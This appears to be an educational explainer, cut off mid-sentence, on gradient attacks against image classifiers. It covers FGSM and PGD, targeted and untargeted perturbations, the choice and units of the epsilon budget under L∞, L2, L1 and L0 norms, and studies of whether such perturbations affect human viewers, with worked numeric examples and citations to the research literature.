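# Gradient attacks on classifiers: the Fast Gradient Sign Method, Projected Gradient Descent, targeted and untargeted perturbations, and the epsilon budget

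## What does a gradient attack change, and what must the attacker know?

A gradient attack alters the input to a trained classifier so that it gives a wrong answer. The attacker computes the derivative of the model's error with respect to each part of the input, then uses these derivatives to choose a small change, which in a photograph may be too slight to see. The attack does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) makes the change in a single step, and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) makes it in many small ones. Most of the research concerns images, but the idea also works on other numerical inputs, and one of the earliest gradient attacks fooled a detector of malicious PDF files.

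### From pixel values to a loss

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, the format of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers. In the simple design that Carlini and Wagner (2016) use as their model case in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a set of constants and applies a nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number.

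The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so that all the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit as well.

Training needs a single number for how bad an answer is, and for classifiers the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

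L = −ln p(y)

A made-up classifier has three classes: pig, airliner and dog. The table gives its logits for a clean picture of a pig and for two altered versions.

| Input | Logits (pig, airliner, dog) | Probability of pig | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 | pig |
| First alteration | 2, 1.5, 0 | 0.57 | 0.55 | pig |
| Second alteration | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24 | 1.41 | airliner |

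The first alteration more than triples the loss but does not change the predicted label. The label depends on the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, which goes from 2 to 0.5 to −1 in the table. Loss is still a good proxy for error. With k classes, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the true class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above ln k guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the label can be right or wrong. With two classes the two thresholds are equal, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)).

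### Gradients for the weights and for the input

A network learns by gradient descent. For each training example, the software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ∂L/∂θ, where θ stands for all the weights. Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight increases. The software then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the loss back towards the input.

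The backward pass that computes gradients for the weights can also continue to the pixels. This gives ∂L/∂x, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has the same shape as the image, with one number per pixel value.

For softmax with cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. For the pig picture, that gives about −0.16 for pig, 0.11 for airliner and 0.04 for dog. Suppose that brightening one particular pixel lowers the pig logit at a rate of 1 and raises the airliner logit at a rate of 2. By the chain rule, the loss rises at a rate of (−0.16)(−1) + (0.11)(2), or about 0.38, so brightening the pixel by 0.01 adds roughly 0.004 to the loss. That is a tiny increase, but an image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and the gradient gives a direction for all of them at once. Goodfellow,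 Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently.

Lecture notes from MIT by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two uses side by side. Training holds the data fixed and looks for weights that make the loss small:

minimise L(θ, x, y) over θ

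An attack holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, the change added to the image, that makes the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over the allowed δ

According to the notes, this should not be surprising. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples drawn from some distribution, and that objective does not include an adversary. A model that does very well on it has met its designers' stated goal, but they had no good reason to expect that it would also resist worst-case changes.

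### Adversarial examples and white-box access

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, with a change small enough that the right answer stays the same. In a common illustration, shown in slides from a University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) course, a model labels a photograph "pig" with 91% probability. After a carefully chosen pattern, multiplied by 0.005, is added to the photograph, the model labels it "airliner" with 99% probability. A model's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly, does not measure this vulnerability because none of those images come from an attacker.

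An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label the attacker chose beforehand. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore lowers the loss for the chosen label instead of raising the loss for the true one. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call the two cases "error-generic" and "error-specific" because older security work had already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

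What the attacker must know follows from the chain rule. One of the founding papers of the subject, Biggio, Corona and colleagues' *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013 and posted online in 2017), writes out the input gradient for a network with a single hidden layer and one output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here vₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, hₖ is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to g. Every factor is either a weight or can be calculated from the weights and the image, so an attacker who knows the weights and how the layers fit together can compute the gradient exactly. Knowing both is called white-box access. The formula doesn't include the training data, so the attacker doesn't need them, although formal definitions of the white-box attacker, such as Biggio and Roli's, usually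 grant access to the data as well. An untargeted attacker also needs the image's true label, which is easy to get for a photograph of a pig.

Few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system, so assuming white-box access, in which the attacker knows the weights, can seem generous to the attacker. Biggio and Roli treat it as the worst case, which shows how far performance could fall if secrecy failed. Carlini and Wagner call it realistic as well as conservative, because an attacker who can only query a model may train a substitute and attack that. Unlike the worst-case argument, theirs depends on how well perturbations transfer from one model to another, which is an empirical matter.

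### Two ways to pose the attacker's problem

An attacker wants to cause a wrong answer and to keep the change to the input small, and these goals conflict. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than 100 attack implementations, sorts gradient attacks into two families according to which goal they hold fixed and which they optimise.

The minimum-norm family asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

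minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model mislabelling x + δ

The fixed-budget family sets a limit ε on the size of the change and does as much damage as it can inside the limit:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In both, ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under a chosen measure, and the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is still an image. FGSM and PGD belong to the second family. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe both as attempts to solve this maximisation, with FGSM taking one step and PGD taking several.

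A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, which shows whether the image is vulnerable at any budget. If a change of size 0.03 fools the classifier, that change is also allowed under any larger limit. A fixed-budget attack gives a yes or no at one value of ε, so a failure at 0.02 doesn't show whether an attack at 0.03 would succeed. An attacker who could solve both problems perfectly would find the same images vulnerable at a given ε, except for the few whose loss ends up in the ambiguous range between ln 2 and ln k.

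An attack is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the loss of a deep network, as a function of its input, has many separate peaks. A minimum-norm attack may return a larger change than necessary, and a fixed-budget attack may stop below the highest loss available within its budget. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is. This is why Carlini and Wagner say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, which is useless if the attack is weak.

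Researchers disagree to some extent about whether an attack should seek the smallest change that causes an error or the most confident error within a fixed budget. Biggio and Roli say the main misconception about evasion attacks, which alter the input to a trained model, is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A real adversary who can alter a file by a certain amount has no reason to alter it less, and will seek the most confident error possible within that limit. The 2013 paper had already given a practical reason for this: a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli accept minimal perturbations as a way to study a model's sensitivity, but not as a security test. They are probably right about security, but the preference for small changes makes more sense given that deep-learning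 work on adversarial examples did not begin as security research.

### Where the attacks came from

People were fooling classifiers before they used gradients to attack deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get spam past a linear filter. A linear filter adds up a fixed weight for each word, so the attacker changes the words with the largest weights. Nonlinear classifiers looked safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against one nonlinear detector, and suspected that its nonlinearity protected it.

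Biggio and Roli recall reading that result and asking what would happen if someone designed the attack for the nonlinear case. The gradient was the obvious tool because it gives the direction in which a classifier's score changes fastest, whatever the function's shape. In the paper that followed, Biggio and colleagues used a classifier that scores malicious inputs as positive and legitimate ones as negative. They moved a malicious input down the score's gradient in small steps, and whenever it moved further than a set distance from the original, they projected it back to the edge of the allowed region. This fixed-budget attack is, in outline, projected gradient descent.

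They first tried it on MNIST digits, with a support vector machine (SVM, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples) trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack, which was not designed to keep its changes invisible, altered a 3 so that the SVM reliably classified it as a 7, although the result barely resembled a 7.

In the PDF experiment, the detector counted keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt a PDF. An attacker with full knowledge of a linear SVM detector could nearly always evade it with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who lacked the model but trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the real detector did only slightly worse.

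Against neural networks, the attack stalled after a few steps on most malicious files because the gradient almost vanished. The factor g(1 − g) in the formula above is close to 0 when g is very close to 0 or 1. This made neural networks seem much more resistant than they were. When the researchers added a term that moved the input towards regions full of legitimate files, the attack progressed again and evaded the networks.

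Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found adversarial examples, and named them, by a different route in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to another class. They expected the background or the structure of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost imperceptible.

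Their version was a targeted, minimum-norm problem: find the smallest δ, in Euclidean length, for which the network gives a chosen label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they replaced it with a weighted sum, which Carlini and Wagner restate as

minimise c · ‖δ‖² + L(θ, x + δ, t)

where t is the chosen label and c sets the price of a large change. If c is too high the image hardly moves and the label stays put, and if it is too low the change is bigger than it needs to be. The method therefore solves the whole problem again and again for different values of c, searching for the one that gives the closest adversarial example. The solver was box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients, here with every pixel confined to the range from 0 to 1.

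The attack worked on every sample they tried, on every network they studied, including AlexNet, whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the deep-learning boom. The average distortion on 64 images was 0.0065, and the altered pictures printed in the paper were all classified as "ostrich".

Random noise is much less effective than a gradient attack. On a small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) caused every image to be misclassified, while random noise about five times as large, at 0.3, caused errors on only 5%. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimisation finds easily. Some of the same images also fooled networks trained separately, even on different data, which is evidence that the effect is not just a quirk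 of one model.

The method was slow because each image needed its own optimisation, repeated for each value of c. Goodfellow and colleagues say this slowness made it impractical at the time to train networks on such examples.

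## What does the epsilon budget limit?

The budget ε caps the size of the perturbation δ, but its value means little without the pixel scale and the way the size is measured. Attacks with ε = 8 and ε = 0.5 may both be standard tests on the same photographs, and the larger number does not by itself make the first attack stronger.

### Four measures of size

Take an image with only four pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.01, 0, 0.02). Researchers use four measures of its size. L∞ is the largest single change, L2 the Euclidean length, L1 the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 the number of values that change at all:

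‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| = 0.03

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²) = √0.0014 ≈ 0.037

‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ| = 0.06

‖δ‖₀ = number of nonzero δᵢ = 3

L1 and L2 come from one formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2, and L∞ is the formula's limit as p grows. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

The region each limit allows is easiest to picture for an image with two pixel values, which can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. An L∞ limit allows a square centred on the point, with sides of length 2ε. An L2 limit allows a disc of radius ε, and an L1 limit allows a diamond whose corners lie ε from the point along each axis. An L0 limit of 1 allows two infinite lines that cross at the point, because either value may change by any amount if the other stays the same. With thousands of values, the square becomes a box, the disc a ball, the diamond a shape with many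 more corners, and the cross a set of flat slices through the image's point.

Under L∞, every pixel can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. Under L1 and L2, all the pixels share one budget. L2 squares each change before adding them up, so one large change uses more of the budget than many small changes with the same total. Under L0, the attacker can change only a few pixels but can turn them fully black or white.

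FGSM and PGD most often use an L∞ budget, which limits how much each value in the input can change. Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument for this norm on the precision of image files. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per value and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two inputs differently if every value differs by less than that. The argument covers only budgets below 1/255, and the customary ones are several times larger.

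Larger budgets need a different justification. In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that a good limit should keep the attacker from reaching an image that really belongs to another class. In his example, which uses MNIST digits, L0, L1 and L2 all put digits of different classes closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. A 7 and a 9 in the example are only 3.21 apart in L2, but 0.996 apart in L∞. An L∞ limit of ε = 0.3 therefore prevents the attacker from turning that 7 into that 9, even though it allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 8.4. Goodfellow grants that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

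### The valid pixel range

Whatever the norm, the altered pixels must also stay within their valid range. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, combine the two limits in one clipping rule, which they apply separately to each colour value of each pixel. If X is the clean value on a scale from 0 to 255, and X′ is the value that the attacker would like, the rule gives

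min{255, X + ε, max{0, X − ε, X′}}

The inner part raises X′ if it is below 0 or more than ε below the clean value. The outer part lowers X′ if it is above 255 or more than ε above the clean value. With ε = 16, an attacker who tries to raise a value from 100 to 130 gets 116, and one who tries to raise 250 to 266 gets 255, a change of only 5.

The attacker therefore has less room to change very dark and very bright pixels. Nearly every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) first rescaled their photographs to the range from 40 to 215 so that the full perturbation would fit at every pixel.

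An L∞ limit and the pixel range both define boxes with parallel sides, so their overlap is also a box and the rule can treat each value independently. An L2 limit combined with the pixel range defines a ball with slices cut off. Projecting a perturbation back into that shape, the step that gives PGD its name, takes more than clipping each value.

### Units and customary budgets

Kurakin and colleagues use integer pixel values from 0 to 255 and would write a budget of eight steps as ε = 8. Much software rescales pixels to run from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Many networks then normalise the input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change δ, because it shifts the clean and perturbed images equally, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 turns 0.031 into about 0.125. If each colour channel has its own standard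 deviation, the budget must be converted separately for each of the three channels.

It is easy to apply ε on the wrong scale, and doing so changes the result. An evaluator who uses 0.031 instead of 0.125 after normalisation gives the attacker a quarter of the intended budget, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Values from older papers need particular care. For one ImageNet picture, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network converts it to real numbers. That bit would be 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 and about 0.008 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the second scale fits better. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 0.1 on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget was therefore a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth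 of the pixel range.

A few L∞ budgets have become standard. The last column of the table gives the L2 length of a perturbation that moves every value by the full ε, which puts it at a corner of the allowed box.

| Test | Budget, pixels from 0 to 1 | Steps out of 255 | L2 length of a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 values) | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 | 1.74 |
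| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values) | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Transfer from one ImageNet model to another | 16/255 ≈ 0.063 | 16 | 24.3 |

The MNIST budget is so much larger because the digits are almost binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier ought to cope with a range of width 0.5, since people can read such digits easily, and set ε at 0.25. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 and, in the same paper, a budget of 8 steps for CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, scores its entries at the ImageNet figure, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026).

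After trying budgets from 2 to 128, Kurakin and colleagues used 16 or less for their remaining experiments, because people saw such perturbations as slight noise, if they noticed them at all, and the attacks still caused many errors. At the top of the range, the one-step attack made the pictures unrecognisable even to people.

An L∞ budget stops making sense above 0.5 when pixels range from 0 to 1, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. With ten equally common classes, any classifier would be right only about one time in ten on these images. Mądry and colleagues made this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Accuracy that high can only mean that the attack, FGSM, failed to find perturbations that would have fooled the classifier. At ε = 0.3, an MNIST digit keeps some contrast, because the attacker can only darken the ink to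 0.7 and brighten the background to 0.3, which leaves a gap of 0.4.

### Converting between norms

The L2 distance from the clean image to a corner of the L∞ ball is ε times the square root of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that is (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74, while the usual L2 budget is 0.5. Measured in L2 distance, the L∞ attacker can move about three and a half times as far from the clean image as the L2 attacker.

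An L2 attacker can use the whole budget of 0.5 on one value and change it by about 128 steps out of 255, while the L∞ limit allows 8. Spread evenly over the image, the same 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3 steps. Each budget allows perturbations that the other excludes, so robustness under one doesn't establish robustness under the other.

A large enough budget in one norm covers a smaller one in another. An L2 ball of radius 1.74 contains the 8/255 L∞ box. An L∞ box must have an ε of at least 0.5 to contain an L2 ball of radius 0.5, and an attacker with that budget can turn any picture grey.

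Training against perturbations in one norm may give some protection against another in practice. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model against L∞ perturbations of 0.3 and found that it kept quite good accuracy under L2 attacks with ε as high as 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. They measured this with one kind of attack on one easy dataset, and the geometry does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

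### Does ε mark what people can see?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that the ε budget does not match human perception, because some images inside it look different from the original and some images outside it look the same. Papers still often describe perturbations inside the budget as imperceptible.

Images that look alike can be far apart in Lp distance. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two CIFAR-10-sized photographs, a dog and a horse, that a network labels "cat" and "truck" after a slight shift and rotation. A person sees the same animal each time, but the altered copies differ from the originals in at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values, by at least 15.83 in L2 and by at least 0.87 in L∞, roughly thirty times the customary budget in both norms. This gap affects defences. *Transfer of Adversarial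 Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against L∞ perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

To test the other condition, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small pictures. One group saw the originals. Another saw adversarial images meant to look unchanged. A third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. For the L0 study, a member of the team made the third group's images by hand in a photo editor, altering about 4.5% of the pixels in each digit. For the L2 and L∞ studies, an algorithm lowered the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

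| Limit | Originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 4.5 to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

These striking results used large budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the customary 0.5, and 0.1 in L∞ is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues and applied it to pixels running from 0 to 1, but Goodfellow and colleagues had used it on preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels, the equivalent would be nearer 0.05, so a confusion of units may have made the test harsher than intended. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might be impossible to fool at lower thresholds, but add that the attacks on networks might then fail too.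 The study doesn't show that an 8/255 box on CIFAR-10 contains pictures that people would mislabel. The argument from rotations is stronger because it holds at any reasonable budget.

The norm is hard to replace. SSIM has similar faults. Sharif and colleagues report a score of 0.95 out of 1 for two portraits with different faces, but only 0.36 for the horse and its rotated copy. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes limiting LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance. LPIPS compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It matches human judgement well, but using it makes the budget depend on another trained network and much harder to describe than "no value changes by more than 8".

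In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) question whether invisibility matters to an attacker. The group included Goodfellow, who had introduced the L∞ limit. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the attacker receives an image drawn from the data and may add a perturbation with norm up to ε. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

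Their examples show how much freedom real attackers have. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate cropping or a bigger border. A spammer composes an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Some attackers do need to avoid suspicion, such as a banned person who walks past a guard in disguise. But the guard has no clean picture to compare with the disguised face, so the distance between the two is irrelevant.

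The usual reply is that a simple limit makes progress measurable. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that norms are an inadequate measure of perceptual similarity, but it adopts an L∞ bound because "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously and results from a simple domain may later extend to realistic ones. Two laboratories that test at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can compare their results, which they could not do if each used its own judgment of what looks the same. This is a good answer to the charge that ε is arbitrary, but it does not address Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint that papers present robustness within ε as security. They accept that the same rules may be worth studying for other reasons.

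### Experiments on human viewers

If perturbations within the customary budgets were invisible, they should have no effect on people. Elsayed and colleagues tested for an effect under conditions that favoured finding one. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network to imitate the blurring of the retina. Their budget of 32 steps out of 255 was large enough for viewers to notice the perturbations. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

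Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down perturbation is an important control because it is just as large and noisy but no longer lines up with the picture. The researchers also showed people images that fitted neither label, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40. People chose the attack's target label more often than chance. With unlimited time, however, they generally classified the perturbed pictures correctly.

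A later study with several of the same researchers, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), used smaller budgets and no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph, with perturbations of between 2 and 16 steps. In one experiment, for example, the attack pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to pick the more cat-like version. The photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, so they could not use its real content to choose.

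People were slightly more likely to choose the version that the networks favoured. Across three such experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, the confidence intervals for the average bias ran from 0.03 to 0.07, where zero would mean that the perturbation had no influence. The bias grew with ε. It appeared only because people had to choose between two otherwise equal pictures, and no one mistook the photograph for a cat.

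Other studies of human viewers have produced mixed results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label various kinds of adversarial images, including patterns like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds that this agreement between people and machines is weak, varies widely between people and images, and falls to near chance once the experimenters control for the choice of images and labels. Much of the dispute concerns conspicuous or synthetic images. Veerabadran and colleagues' paired photographs are closer to the attacks that ε describes, so their evidence is more relevant here.

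Perturbations within the usual budgets can influence people slightly, and the influence increases gradually with the budget, so ε does not mark the threshold of human vision. There is much better support for the weaker claim that, within these budgets, a person with time to look will still give the picture its original label. Robustness tests depend on this claim because they count a change in the classifier's answer as an error.

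### Outside the region

Even if a model resisted every perturbation within ε, that would constrain its labels only on images close to natural ones. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models nonetheless place the boundaries between categories where people do.

One study tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist L∞ perturbations of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, it searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two models confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, and each of the 1,008 pictures received ten judgements. On the pictures made to target it, each model matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

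The design partly explains the first result. The two targeted models give opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them must agree with the viewer, and the average over all four models has to be 50%. Individual models could still have differed from that average. One that categorised as people do could have scored about as well as the human majority while the others fell below half, but none did. A more telling comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, the researchers found no significant link between accuracy under attack and agreement with people.

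Reznik and colleagues stress that this is not a failure of robustness in the technical sense, because their pictures were not confined to small neighbourhoods of natural images. Training within a 4/255 box gives a model no direct guidance about where to place its category boundaries outside that box. They tested only ImageNet models trained for that one norm and budget, so models trained under other limits might behave differently.

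## How does the Fast Gradient Sign Method find a perturbation in one step?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate around the clean image. Under that assumption the most damaging perturbation has a simple formula, and the attacker needs only one gradient to compute it. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 with the rule

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

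The sign function turns each positive entry of the gradient into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by exactly ε, up or down. The attacker then clips any value that falls outside the valid pixel range.

### From the loss to a dot product

Because the loss of a deep network is too irregular to maximise exactly, FGSM replaces it with its linear approximation at the clean image. Writing g for the gradient ∂L/∂x,

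L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

where g·δ is the dot product, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the pixel values. The attacker can't change L(x), so only the dot product matters.

Under an L∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one term at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Put together, these choices give

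δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the approximate loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|

The size of gᵢ affects how much moving a pixel changes the loss, but not how far the pixel should move. A pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10, because moving it less would not let the other move further.

In their paper on physical attacks, Kurakin and colleagues note that the method needs only one call to backpropagation but isn't guaranteed to produce a wrong label. It relies on a linear approximation of the loss that becomes exact only as the step shrinks to zero, so the approximation can be inaccurate for a step of size ε.

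Logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, is an exception because FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the whole L∞ box. The model's margin is a linear function of the pixels, and its loss rises whenever the margin falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25.

### The L2 version and dual norms

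An L2 limit makes the pixels share one budget, so the attacker should spend more of it where the gradient is larger. The dot product equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when δ points the same way as g and uses the full length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, which raises the approximate loss by ε · ‖g‖₂

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) lists this step among the alternatives to FGSM. The step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, which the sign function discards.

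The two steps differ because the regions have different shapes. A linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and the signs of g determine which one. On a ball, it reaches its maximum at the surface point in the direction of g from the center.

Dual norms cover both cases in one definition. The dual of a norm measures how much a perturbation of size 1 can achieve against a given gradient:

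‖g‖* = max g·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L∞ are duals of each other and L2 is its own dual. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use this to show that, to a first approximation, every such attack raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

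### A classifier with four pixels

A made-up linear classifier shows the whole calculation. It takes four-pixel images and has four weights for each class. Every pixel in the clean image is 0.5.

| Class | Weights | Logit of the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 3, 3, −3 | 3 |
| Dog | 1, 4, 0, −1 | 2 |
| Truck | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The true class is cat, which leads dog by 1. Softmax gives cat a probability of 0.705, dog 0.259 and truck 0.035, so the loss is 0.35. To get the gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker weights each wrong class by its probability:

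g = 0.259 × (dog weights − cat weights) + 0.035 × (truck weights − cat weights) ≈ (−0.62, 0.15, −0.88, 0.62)

The signs are (−, +, −, +), so FGSM darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.65). The cat logit drops to 2.1, the dog logit rises to 2.3, and the classifier's prediction becomes "dog". The linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.69, but the true value is 0.85. The logits here are linear, but softmax and the logarithm make the loss curve upwards, so the approximation is too low.

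The cat–dog lead determines the exact budget at which the label changes. Subtracting the dog weights from the cat weights gives (2, −1, 3, −2), and the FGSM step moves each input against the sign of its entry. This reduces the lead by (2 + 1 + 3 + 2)ε = 8ε. The lead starts at 1, so the label flips once ε exceeds 1/8, or 0.125. The next table compares this result with the best attack on the lead under two other norms.

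| Limit | Best perturbation | Fall in the lead | ε needed to flip the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Every pixel by ε | 8ε | 0.125 |
| L2 | Each pixel in proportion to its weight | 4.24ε | 0.236 |
| L1 | The third pixel only, by ε | 3ε | 0.333 |

The numbers 8, 4.24 and 3 are the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of (2, −1, 3, −2), as the duality rule predicts. We can't use them to rank the attacks, because each ε is measured in a different norm. When each perturbation is just large enough to flip the label, the L∞ perturbation has an L2 length of 0.25, slightly more than the L2 attack needs. The L2 perturbation changes the third pixel by 0.167, which exceeds the L∞ limit of 0.125.

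An L2 step along the gradient of the loss must have length 0.237 to reach dog, compared with 0.236 along the gradient of the lead. The loss also depends on the score for truck, which turns its gradient slightly away from the shortest route to dog. An attacker who wanted the classifier to answer "truck" would use a different gradient.

Random changes of the same size are much less effective. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.15 with equal probability, there are 16 possible patterns, and only the one FGSM chooses changes the label.

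### Small changes that add up

Four pixels need a conspicuous change, and real images need far less. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference by the number of inputs. For a linear score with weights w, the perturbed image scores w·x + w·δ. With δ = ε · sign(w), the second term is

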